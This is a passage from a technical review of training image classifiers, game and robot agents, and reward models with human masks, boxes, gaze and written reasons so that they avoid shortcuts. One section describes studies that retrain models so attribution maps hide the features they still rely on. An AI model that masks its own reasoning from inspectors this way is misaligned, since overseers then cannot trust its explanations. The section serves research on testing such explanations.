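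Ordinary image classifiers do respond to such holes. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that masks over objects such as obelisks and sunglasses can reveal the class, because the outline is distinctive and the fill colour is close to the object's. The fill can also add evidence for something that isn't there. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a photograph of a flatworm with regions blanked out. A ResNet-50 network classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, regardless of which regions were missing.

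The effect of removing parts of an image depends on the type of network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly as random square patches were removed from small photographs, while a vision transformer kept its predictions even with large parts missing.

Changing the fill from image to image stops the model from learning one particular colour, but a visible edge still reveals the outline. Hiding some random extra regions makes the outline less informative, as do the circles that Dembinsky and colleagues used. Another remedy, layer masking, applies the mask inside the network's layers instead of painting over the pixels. Teams can test for this leak directly by training a small classifier on the masks alone. If the classifier can predict which clip people preferred, the reward model can also use the masks to predict it. None of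 these studies measured the leak in a reward model, or in any model trained on marks from raters.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when training data contain two shortcuts and a method removes only one. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. The model has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background (an alley for city cars, a forest road for country cars) and 95% have a matching object (a fire hydrant for city cars, a cow for country cars). The two cues vary independently, so only 0.25% of the cars have neither a matching background nor a matching object.

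The experiment used no human marks. SUBG uses shortcut labels to discard training images until the groups are equal in size. Last Layer Ensemble, the team's own method, trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image and combines the layers. The table gives accuracy on data like the training set, then the change in points when one or both cues are unusual.

| Training | Accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
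|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the objects made the background problem about four times as large. Three other methods that used labels for only one shortcut also made the other shortcut worse, whichever one was labeled.

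Li and colleagues also found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. There is weaker evidence that fixing one ImageNet shortcut strengthens another. Training on changed backgrounds raised the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but the class has only 50 test images, so the difference is three photographs. The same training slightly reduced the accuracy lost across all classes when a watermark was added.

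Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the UrbanCars pattern with a simplified linear model in which each cue adds to the correct answer's score when it matches the label and subtracts from it when it doesn't. Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the object 2. A car with an unusual background but a matching object scores 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the model is right. If training removes the object cue, the score falls to −1 and the model is wrong, because the object had happened to offset the misleading background. When both cues are unusual, removing the object cue raises the score from −3 to −1, though the model is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group, even when it harms other groups.

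The same effect appeared in photographs. Alavi added a background and a watermark to pictures of birds as shortcuts, then trained on copies with one of the two randomised. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds where only the background was unusual, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising both shortcuts raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.2%. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight added shortcuts, removing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points when only the other four were misleading.

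The same theory covers edits that destroy the real reason but keep the label, as mask-based augmentation does when a rater marks the wrong place. Let p be how often the real reason agrees with the label in training, and let s be how often the one remaining shortcut does (0.5 if none remains). With equally common classes, the model gets every group right only if the share of bad edits stays below

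$$\delta^{*} = \frac{p - s}{2p - 1}$$

For p = 0.95 and s = 0.9, the limit is 5.6%, compared with 50% when no shortcut is left. A few bad marks can therefore do serious damage while another shortcut remains. When only the background of the bird pictures was randomised, swapping the bird for one of the other class in 5% of the edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Checking a small sample of each type of edit by hand caught the problem, since all 50 sampled bird swaps were bad. A second rater could check a sample of marks in the same way.

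None of these models was a reward model. A linear reward model fits its preferences by the same kind of regression, so the same arithmetic should apply where Alavi's assumptions hold. Marking the region that justifies the answer has one advantage over methods that target a known shortcut, because an outline around the car excludes both the background and the cow, though not a shortcut on the car itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, adds that testing for known shortcuts can't reveal that a model has switched to an unknown one.

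### A clean map over the same behaviour

Several teams have changed attribution maps on purpose to show how little they can mean. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained ImageNet classifiers with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\| h - m \|^2$$

where h is the attribution map, d is its number of values and m is a fixed pattern, such as a frame around the edge of the picture. This is explanation supervision with a meaningless mark. When the team targeted Grad-CAM maps, between 82% and 97% of the maps on new images came close enough to the frame to count as fooled, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points.

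To test whether the models now used different pixels, the team took a network they had retrained so that its map no longer highlighted its most important pixels. Erasing pixels in the order given by the original map hurt this network's performance as much as it hurt the original network's. Erasing them in the order given by the new map did less damage than erasing them at random. The retrained network still depended on the old regions, even though its map no longer highlighted them.

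Comparing several kinds of map can expose this. Retraining against Grad-CAM seldom changed the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score back through the network. Maps that average the gradient over many noisy copies of an image were also harder to manipulate, with a drop of about 10 points in accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five.

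Even when several attribution methods agree that a feature matters little, the model may still rely on it. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) trained models on tables of personal data and penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to one sensitive column, such as gender. The penalty is almost the same as that of Ross and colleagues, with the column in place of the unmarked pixels. In a dataset for predicting income, it lowered gender's ranking under six attribution methods at once. One of them had placed gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before the penalty and for about five afterwards. Accuracy hardly changed, and across four datasets the models did not become consistently fairer.

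Dimanov and colleagues describe this as concealment, but their results also fit another explanation. One of the six methods, LIME, measures how the output changes when the inputs are changed. It also ranked gender much lower after the penalty, so the gender column may really have lost its influence. A model can remain unfair without that column if it uses other columns that correlate with gender. Whether the model hid its use of gender or replaced it with another shortcut, the map would mislead an inspector.

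Ordinary explanation supervision isn't meant to produce misleading maps, but it can also improve a model's maps far more than its behaviour, as Dembinsky and colleagues found with attribution penalties. Nobody has run the map-fooling experiments on a reward model, although neither loss requires the model to output a class.

Reliance tests avoid the problem because they measure the output, but a test that only counts changed predictions can miss a shortcut. In Alavi's test with eight planted shortcuts, randomising any one of them rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed predictions revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the model's internal score revealed all eight. A reliance test on a reward model should therefore record the change in a clip's score, even if the clip still scores higher than the one it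 is compared with.

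## Agents trained with human gaze and boxes

Nearly all the studies below supervise a policy or a value function (a prediction of how much reward will follow an action). Only one also supervises a network that learns a reward. The results are still relevant to reward models because the input is the same (game frames or camera images) and the decisions come in sequences, which create shortcuts.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings made inside the cab. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the car can learn to brake when that light is on and ignore the traffic lights. Once the car drives itself, the dashboard light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may never brake. This failure is called causal confusion, and the misleading cue is called a confounder. A reward model trained on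 clips of careful driving could learn to base its scores on the same light.

Marks can make an agent learn faster or score higher without changing the reasons for its actions, for example by helping it find small objects sooner. To show that the reasons improved, a study has to make a known shortcut fail and check whether an agent trained with marks then performs better than one trained without them. Even that result may not carry over to reward models, because a policy trained on a reward model searches for inputs that fool that model, and an imitating policy isn't subjected to such a search.

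### Boxes drawn during training

In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) asked trainers to watch an agent's recent play, label its actions good or bad, and box the objects that mattered. Their method, EXPAND, makes several copies of each frame, with everything outside the boxes blurred by different amounts. The agent's network estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action, and training penalises any change in these estimates between the frame and its blurred copies. This penalty is close to the invariance loss given earlier for reward models, because the estimates are also scores. The agent also learns from the game's own reward and from the good and bad labels, which apply to the blurred copies too.

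The experiments covered five tasks: Pixel-Taxi, a grid game in which a taxi must deliver the right passenger, and the Atari games Pong, Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge (first room only). In the main experiments, trained agents judged the actions and the boxes came from hand-written rules. EXPAND learned to play Pixel-Taxi and Pong almost perfectly with 35% less play and feedback than methods that used only the labels. On Enduro, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 steps, compared with 120,000 for an earlier label-only method. On Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes made no difference.

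Enduro was the only game with human trainers. In at most 30 minutes, they gave an average of 2,026 labels with boxes, or 2,405 without. The boxes took little time because software tracked the cars and lanes, so the trainer only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. Over three runs, the agent trained with boxes again learned faster.

Guan and colleagues also tried a loss that penalised differences between the agent's attention map and the boxes. It produced no usable policy on any of the five tasks, perhaps because matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward. Another baseline, which predicted the relevant regions and masked the rest of the frame, helped only on Pong. As in the classifier tests, changing the image worked better than supervising a map, although the team tried only one version of the attention loss.

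All of these gains are in speed or score, and no task contained a shortcut that later stopped working. In Pixel-Taxi, the team shuffled the passengers' positions in every episode so that the agent couldn't memorise them. This removed a likely shortcut, so the boxes weren't tested on it.

### Heatmaps as an extra input

ViSaRL, the method of Liang and colleagues, gives the agent a predicted heatmap along with the image. On four simulated robot tasks, this raised average success from 46% to 58% with a convolutional network and from 48% to 65% with a transformer. Using the heatmap to darken the image outside the highlighted regions lowered the convolutional network's success to 36%.

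The team also tested agents in scenes with new background colours or videos playing behind the action. ViSaRL's returns were higher than the baselines' by 19% with new colours and 35% with videos. However, the baselines were two other methods of learning from images, and neither was the same transformer trained without heatmaps, so some of the gain may come from the transformer or its pretraining. An unfamiliar background can also confuse an agent even if it never relied on the old one.

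On a physical robot, ten marked frames per task raised successes from 14 to 27 out of 40. Two of the four tasks included distractor objects, but no object had served as a shortcut in training.

### Gaze and the previous action

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used gaze recorded while people played 20 Atari games. Their loss compares the gaze map g with the activity f′ in the network's last convolutional layer, rescaled to add up to 1:

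$$L_{\text{gaze}} = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\log\frac{g_{ij}}{f'_{ij}}$$

The loss is meant to penalise the network for having little activity where the player looked, without penalising activity elsewhere. But because the network's normalised activity, f′, adds up to 1, activity elsewhere still raises the loss. If all the gaze falls on one location, the loss is 0.69 when that location has half the activity and 0.11 when it has 90%.

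With 15 minutes of play to imitate, the gaze loss improved scores on 19 of the 20 games, by an average of 95%.

The team also added the loss to T-REX, which trains a reward network on ranked pairs of clips using the Bradley-Terry formula. This comes closest to a reward model trained on human preferences, but the clips were ranked by game score rather than by people. Policies trained on the resulting reward scored higher on 15 of the 20 games. The average improvement was 390%, with a standard error of 204 percentage points, which suggests that a few games account for much of it. The experiment did not test whether the reward network relied on a shortcut.

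A separate experiment did test a known shortcut that fails once the agent plays, though only in policies trained by imitation. Saran and colleagues drew the player's previous action on each training frame. People often repeat an action for several frames, so the previous action predicts the next one well. When the agent plays, the previous action is its own, and copying it only repeats what the agent last did. Adding this cue cut the average score by 47.8% for plain imitation and by 34.0% with the gaze loss.

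### The argument behind GABRIL

Banayeeanzade and colleagues first prove that gaze could, under ideal conditions, make a policy immune to confounders. They divide the policy into an image encoder ψ and a final part f that picks the action, so that π(o) = f(ψ(o)) for an image o. Another function φ recovers the expert's gaze map g from the encoder's output.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that changing a confounder, such as the dashboard light, never changes where the expert looks. The second is that φ is invertible, so the encoder's output can be worked out from the gaze map alone. It follows that

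$$\pi(o) = f(\psi(o)) = f(\phi^{-1}(g))$$

The action then depends only on the gaze, and the dashboard light can't affect the gaze, so it can't affect the action either.

Neither assumption holds in practice. A driver may look at the same spot whether the traffic light is red or green, so an encoder that kept only the gaze map would lack the information needed to decide when to brake. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that a useful encoder must keep more than this, so φ is not invertible, and the extra information could include the dashboard light. They also concede that "even a human expert may get distracted by the confounders", and a driver who glances at the dashboard light marks it as a reason for the action. Gaze can also shift with the equipment, as Ishida and colleagues found with robot controls.

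The proof therefore motivates the training method but doesn't guarantee that it works. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary imitation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,\big\|\phi(\psi(o)) - g\big\|^2$$

where M is the number of pixels. To compute φ, the team averages the size of the last convolutional layer's activations at each location, applies a softmax (which makes the values positive and add up to 1), and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The gaze mask g also includes gaze from nearby frames, because people remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what they will need. In the Atari games, the weight of a gaze point falls by 30% for each frame of distance.

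The softmax rescales the map to a fixed total, so this penalty has the same weakness as other losses on rescaled maps. The match can improve while the policy still uses the confounder.

### Atari with and without the confounder

The team recorded 1,160 minutes of expert play on 15 Atari games. They trained each method on the normal games and on confounded versions with the previous action drawn on the frame, with eight training runs per game. The methods included the loss from Saran and colleagues and a blur-based loss from *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024). They also included GRIL, which predicts gaze alongside the action, and OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze.

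The middle columns give each method's average gain over plain imitation. The last column gives the share of its normal score that each method loses in the confounded version, averaged over the games.

| Training | Gain, normal games | Gain, confounded games | Score lost to the confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | – | – | 30% |
| ViSaRL | −11.8% | −1.4% | 22% |
| Loss of Saran and colleagues | +1.4% | +0.8% | 30% |
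| Loss of Biswas and colleagues | +1.3% | +0.6% | 30% |
| GRIL | +5.2% | +12.8% | 25% |
| GABRIL | +13.0% | +27.1% | 22% |
| OREO (no gaze) | +13.0% | +11.3% | 31% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | +21.9% | +29.3% | 24% |

OREO matched GABRIL on the normal games, so a gain of that size doesn't require human gaze. But the confounder hurt OREO as much as it hurt plain imitation, while GABRIL lost a smaller share of its score than plain imitation did in 13 of the 15 games. Adding GABRIL to OREO also reduced the drop in score. This is the best evidence among the agent studies here that gaze-based training makes a policy rely less on a known shortcut.

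GABRIL removed only about a quarter of the damage done by the confounder. On Demon Attack, it still lost 61% of its score, compared with 64% for plain imitation. A small loss can also be misleading by itself, because ViSaRL lost as small a share as GABRIL but started from a lower score and ended up slightly below plain imitation.

Saran and colleagues' loss function gave no protection here, contrary to their own results. The two teams used different recordings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues collected their own because they found that plain imitation worked poorly on an earlier public set. The benefit seems to depend on the details of the method and the data.

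GABRIL also can't handle shortcuts that depend on changes between frames rather than on a region of the image. An agent that receives several frames can often infer its previous action from how things moved, and a gaze map can't separate that information from the movement of the objects that matter.

### Driving

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also collected 200 recorded drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, on ten tasks they considered especially prone to causal confusion. GABRIL improved on plain imitation's driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. They trained only one model per method. They also did not plant or remove a confounder, so the higher scores are not direct evidence that the agent drove better for the right reasons.

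Biswas and colleagues began with a driving model that already showed signs of a shortcut. After stopping at a red light, it sometimes set off when the opposing traffic moved, although its own light was still red. They recorded about 70 minutes of driving and gaze in virtual reality, then blurred either the places where drivers had looked or everything else. If d_gaze and d_rest are the resulting changes in the network's internal values, the loss is

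$$L_{\text{gaze}} = \max(d_{\text{rest}} - d_{\text{gaze}} + \alpha,\; 0)$$

where α is the margin by which the places drivers looked at must matter more. With a margin of 1, a network with d_gaze = 5 and d_rest = 3 has no loss, even though the rest of the scene still affects it considerably.

The table gives the driving score, out of 100, and the overlap between the human gaze and a map of the regions where blurring affects the model. "Mixed" data combine the human drives with a larger set of drives recorded from a program.

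| Further training | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives, driving and gaze losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Mixed drives, driving loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Mixed drives, driving and gaze losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Program's drives and program-made gaze, both losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

The model whose map best matched human gaze could hardly drive, probably because training on so little data made it lose what it had learned before. The model with the best driving score had a map that overlapped with human gaze no more than the original model's did. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on mixed drives, where gaze raised the driving score from 7.81 to 9.61. Biswas and colleagues didn't report whether the red-light mistake became rarer, so the higher score doesn't show that the model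 stopped relying on the shortcut.

### Newer robot policies

Work in 2026 has moved to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, trained the attention weights of such a model to match gaze predicted by software. Average success on four sets of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. When training put far more emphasis on matching the gaze, average success fell to 41.6%.

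They also tested three of the sets under changed lighting, which lowered the ordinary model's score by an average of 6.6 points and the gaze-trained model's by 4.6. Camera noise lowered their scores by 4.8 and 3.9 points. The gaze-trained model was slightly more robust, but under both changes, any cue that had predicted the right action in training still predicted it.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the predicted gaze with real gaze from 20 people operating a robot through its cameras. Across 18 tasks on a physical robot, the average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The gain was again in success rate, and no known shortcut was removed.

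*ActGaze* (2026), which guides a robot policy towards regions relevant to its actions, also shows the limits of marking a location. When the team scattered extra Lego bricks around the target brick, the guided policy succeeded 15 times out of 20 and the unguided policy 13 times, a difference that could easily be luck. Under strong lighting, both policies succeeded 11 times. Lighting changes the relevant region along with everything else, as a colour cast does.

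*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for playing Atari games. The system describes each frame with statements such as "the player is close to an enemy", each with a probability, and chooses actions using weighted logical rules. It multiplies each probability by the share of predicted gaze on the objects involved, so an enemy that attracts little predicted gaze has little influence on the rules. This is a more direct restriction than a penalty on a map.

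On Asterix, the average score was 6,308 with gaze and 2,519 without. The version without gaze got worse as the training data grew, and Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it was fitting spurious correlations. They did not identify a particular correlation or test the agent with it removed, so this explanation is a guess.

### Shuffled gaze

None of the Atari, driving or ViSaRL studies reports a run with random or shuffled marks. Several made weaker comparisons, all of which measured score or success:

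- Saran and colleagues replaced gaze with a map of movement on the screen, which produced smaller gains. They also found that part of the improvement from an earlier gaze method came from its larger network.
- Guan and colleagues blurred whole frames or cropped them at random. Neither helped, but blurring a whole frame also hides the relevant objects. Random boxes of the same size would have been a fairer test.
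- Liang and colleagues replaced the heatmap with a map of depth or of surface angles, and neither clearly improved on the image alone. The gain from the heatmap therefore didn't come merely from having an extra input.
- Pani and colleagues found that real gaze worked better than generic targets for shaping attention, which is the closest of these comparisons to a random-mark control.

Shuffled gaze would be most informative in the confounded Atari games. As Biswas and colleagues point out about the test by Saran and colleagues, the previous action always appears in the same part of the screen. Players seldom need to look there, so gaze from a different frame would usually leave that area unmarked too. If shuffled gaze protected GABRIL just as well, the benefit would come from information about which parts of the screen players generally ignore, not about what mattered at each moment. That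 information would be enough to suppress a cue in a fixed corner, but not one that moves or appears next to the objects people watch.

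## Reward models for robots and control

EXPAND and GABRIL use human marks to train the part of an agent that values or chooses actions. The studies below use human feedback to correct the learned reward itself, so they are the most direct evidence on whether marks help reward models. People can give this feedback by naming a feature, picking a moment in a clip, drawing a box around a region, writing a sentence or moving an object.

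Three of the studies include a shortcut and then break it, but a program or the researchers supplied the feedback. The studies with real participants had no known shortcut to break. None of the studies trains a reward model on image regions that people marked and then tests it with the shortcut reversed.

### Asking which feature mattered

The simplest way to learn why people prefer one robot trajectory to another is to ask them, as Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) did. People compared two trajectories and then selected the feature that influenced their choice. Karalus (2024) notes in *Tell me why* that these answers could improve learning, but that the method needs a linear reward and complete trajectories.

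Such an answer can add a lot in the two-feature example, where comparisons constrain only the sum of the pushing weight w₁ and the background weight w₂. If the rater chooses "pushing" and the model is trained so that pushing contributes more to the difference, then w₁ must be larger than w₂. When the background reverses, the better clip still leads by w₁ − w₂, so the model ranks the pair correctly. However, the rater needs a list of features to choose from, and a model trained on raw images doesn't come with one.

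Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), have a tester check the model's reasons. Their method, REVEALE, learns a reward from ranked trajectories, then shows the tester the reward for a state and an attribution of that reward to the state's features. If the tester rejects the attribution, they either supply the correct one or choose the better of two, which come from different reward functions that REVEALE sampled.

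In one example, a driver always stops for a person walking dogs, and no dog ever crosses alone. A reward for stopping for "a person with dogs" fits the data as well as one for stopping for "a person or a dog". A low attribution to "dog" distinguishes the two rewards before the car meets a dog without a person.

For a linear reward R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s, the gradient with respect to the features is w at every state. One correct gradient attribution therefore gives all the weights. An attribution that shows only absolute values leaves up to 2^d combinations of signs for d features, or 32 for five features. If the tester chooses between pairs of random attributions, each choice halves the remaining volume of possible weights on average. Removing x% of the volume takes

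$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

choices, or about seven for 99%.

These results assume a tester who can supply w and therefore already knows the reward function. Mahmud and colleagues also acknowledge that real attributions may not be random in the way the proof requires. A small volume can still leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 features, a region with 1% of the original volume can be more than 95% as wide as the original in every direction.

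For neural networks, REVEALE adds a loss on the distance between the model's attribution and the correct one. If the tester chose between two attributions, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mark}} = -\log\frac{e^{-\alpha D_1}}{e^{-\alpha D_1}+e^{-\alpha D_2}}$$

where D₁ and D₂ are the distances from the model's attribution to the chosen and rejected ones, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to them. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to explanations instead of clips.

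The team tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains. In WaterWorld, the water is always in the same grid squares during training and elsewhere in the test, so location is a shortcut. In CoinRush, the coins and enemies have fixed colours in training, but these can change in the test. In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tend to have bad accident records. The other two domains leave something out of the training data. LavaLand's training data has no lava, and DogWalk is the example with the dogs.

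An oracle supplied the correct attributions and choices, and the paper reports no human participants. The table shows the average reward in the test environments over 60 runs when the feedback consisted of choices between two attributions.

| Domain | Rankings only | Gradients | Absolute gradients | LIME | Policy using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
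| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |

Extra rankings stopped improving accuracy after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for the others, but feedback on attributions recovered nearly all the lost reward in WaterWorld and CoinRush. This is good evidence that such feedback can remove a shortcut from a learned reward, at least when the inputs are named features and the tester makes no mistakes.

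In DogWalk, the absolute gradients showed that dogs mattered but not whether they were good or bad, and the resulting policy did far worse than one trained on rankings alone. A box around a dog is ambiguous in the same way. Preferences can usually determine whether the boxed object raises or lowers the score, but not if the training clips never show the case that matters.

### Highlighting moments

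A preference is a single judgment of a clip that may contain many separate events. POLITE (2024) lets people highlight the good and bad parts, so that training doesn't spread the credit evenly over the whole clip. Holk, Marta and Leite, who developed POLITE, also wrote *PREDILECT* (2024), which derives the highlights from reasons that people type.

GPT-4, a language model, receives the rater's sentence and a short list of features, such as speed and distance to people. For each feature the rater mentioned, it returns whether the rater approved and whether the value was high or low. A search then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest. Training raises the reward on approved stretches, h⁺, and lowers it on the others, h⁻:

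$$L = L_{\text{pref}} - \alpha_+ \sum_{h^+} r(h^+) + \alpha_- \sum_{h^-} r(h^-)$$

where r(h) is the discounted reward over the stretch. The signs here follow the paper's description of what the loss should do. Its printed equations have them the other way round.

This loss doesn't protect against a shortcut that is present throughout a clip. All the highlights come from preferred clips, so if every preferred clip has a blue background, the model can raise the reward on the highlighted stretches by giving blue more weight. The highlight marks when something good happened but not which part of the scene was responsible.

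Holk and colleagues tested the method with 40 online workers, who compared videos of a simulated robot moving among three people towards a goal. Half of the workers gave only preferences, and the other half could also type reasons. Each worker compared 20 pairs of videos, or 400 pairs per group, and the second group gave a reason for 61% of their preferences. The policy trained with reasons levelled off at a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the policy trained without them.

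Holk and colleagues ran one of the few tests in which real people gave reasons for the preferences that trained a reward model. They attribute the gain to less causal confusion, but they didn't plant a shortcut or test for one. Different people also supplied the two sets of preferences, so some of the gain could come from differences between the groups.

Translating words into highlights also introduced errors. GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller on the features in 86% of cases and on the rater's approval in 77%. About 12% of the time, it named a feature that the rater had not mentioned.

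### A right-reasons loss for preferences

Karalus's method is the closest to Ross and colleagues'. It adds a loss on input gradients to a reward model trained on preferences. The annotator chooses the better of two clips and marks the important time steps in each (eₜ = 1 if marked, 0 if not).

The model's attribution for a step comes from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. Karalus uses 16 copies and adds up the size of the average gradient over all K inputs at that step, which are the numbers describing the robot's state and action:

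$$\xi_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\frac{\partial r(x_t+\epsilon_i)}{\partial x_{t,k}}\right|$$

The loss then treats ξₜ as a prediction of whether the annotator marked the step:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = -\sum_t \Big[e_t\log\sigma(\xi_t) + (1-e_t)\log\big(1-\sigma(\xi_t)\big)\Big]$$

An attribution of zero gives a loss of 0.69 for any step. Raising it to 2 cuts the loss to 0.13 if the annotator marked the step and increases it to 2.13 if not. Karalus softens the marks slightly, so that the model doesn't have to match them exactly, and adds a penalty on the total attribution because people usually mark only a few steps.

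The published weights are 0.25 for the mark loss and 0.23 for this second penalty, on total attribution. Near zero, an extra unit of attribution on a marked step lowers the weighted mark loss by 0.125 but raises the weighted penalty by 0.23, so the penalty dominates. Together, the two terms make the reward model less sensitive at every step, with about three times as much pressure on unmarked steps as on marked ones. This smoothing alone could improve learning.

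The marks also can't separate two cues in the same time step. ξₜ sums the gradients over all inputs, so sensitivity to the background counts as much as sensitivity to the arm. Karalus chose whole steps because many robots combine several sensors, and people may find the individual readings hard to interpret.

The tests used three simulated walking and running tasks: Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each method had 700 comparisons and ten runs of 2 million steps. The baseline was PEBBLE, an existing method that learns from preferences alone. A program provided all the feedback, taking preferences from the true reward and marks from integrated gradients applied to a policy that had already learned the task. The marks therefore show which steps were important to that policy, which may not be the steps that made one clip better than the other.

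The average learning curve was higher with marks on all three tasks, but the gain was clear only on Hopper, as the confidence intervals overlapped on Walker and HalfCheetah. Both methods eventually reached the same reward, so the preferences alone were enough to learn these tasks. Karalus also simulated five kinds of human error, and the marks gave a significant gain in several of those tests.

Karalus did not plant a shortcut, so faster learning on Hopper is not evidence that the reward model relied on better reasons. Karalus also did not run controls with random marks or with only the penalty on total attribution. Without those controls, smoothing could explain the gain, much as regularisation explained HINT's gain in visual question answering.

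### Boxes without a test

Marking regions for robot feedback is already practical. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform where annotators can give several kinds of feedback, including boxes around relevant objects. As with EXPAND, software finds and tracks the objects, and the annotator removes the irrelevant ones.

The platform's design follows ViSaRL in turning the boxes into a predicted heatmap that the policy receives as input. The heatmap isn't used in the reward model's loss. The paper reports experiments with ordinary comparisons, comparisons on individual attributes such as speed, and marks on key moments, but none with boxes.

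These experiments give a reason to be careful with simulated feedback. On the Atari game Breakout, policies trained on crowdworkers' comparisons scored 33.5, while those trained on comparisons computed from the game's own reward scored 3.0. On Pong, the scores were 18.6 and 18.5 respectively. Real and simulated marks may also lead to very different results.

### Reasons in words

Hwang and colleagues built their background and cube tests to evaluate ReCouPLe, a method that trains reward models on preferences with a short written reason, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the task description and the reason into lists of numbers, θ and ψ. A trainable encoder turns the clip τ into a list of the same length, φ(τ), and the reward is r = φ(τ)·θ.

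ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The reward splits the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Take a two-dimensional case with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). If the preferred clip has φ = (3, 1) and the rejected one has φ = (1, 2), the rewards are:

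| | r∥ (along the reason) | r⊥ (the rest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred clip | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Rejected clip | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Three losses then shape the encoder:

- **Reason loss.** This is the Bradley-Terry loss computed from r∥ alone. The lead of 1.6 gives the human choice a probability of 83%.
- **Consistency loss.** The strict version penalises any difference in r⊥ between the clips, here (−0.6)² = 0.36. The looser version trains the lead in r∥ to exceed the lead in r⊥, and adds the ordinary preference loss.
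- **Ratio penalty.** This applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the reward's size. It keeps the encoder from putting the whole reward into r∥.

The strict consistency loss comes closest to penalizing a reward model for relying on anything outside a marked region, because it stops features unrelated to the stated reason from explaining the preference.

The next table gives the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly after the shortcut was reversed, averaged over three runs. The cube columns are for the picking task, where the larger cube was red in training. "Simple reason loss" also trains φ·ψ to be higher for the preferred clip, but doesn't restrict the rest of the reward.

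| Training | Cubes, numerical input, two tasks | Cubes, images, two tasks | Cubes, images, four tasks | Backgrounds, pushing | Backgrounds, pushing with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task | 54.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Preferences, several tasks | 60.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| Simple reason loss | 62.0% | 29.0% | 80.7% | – | – |
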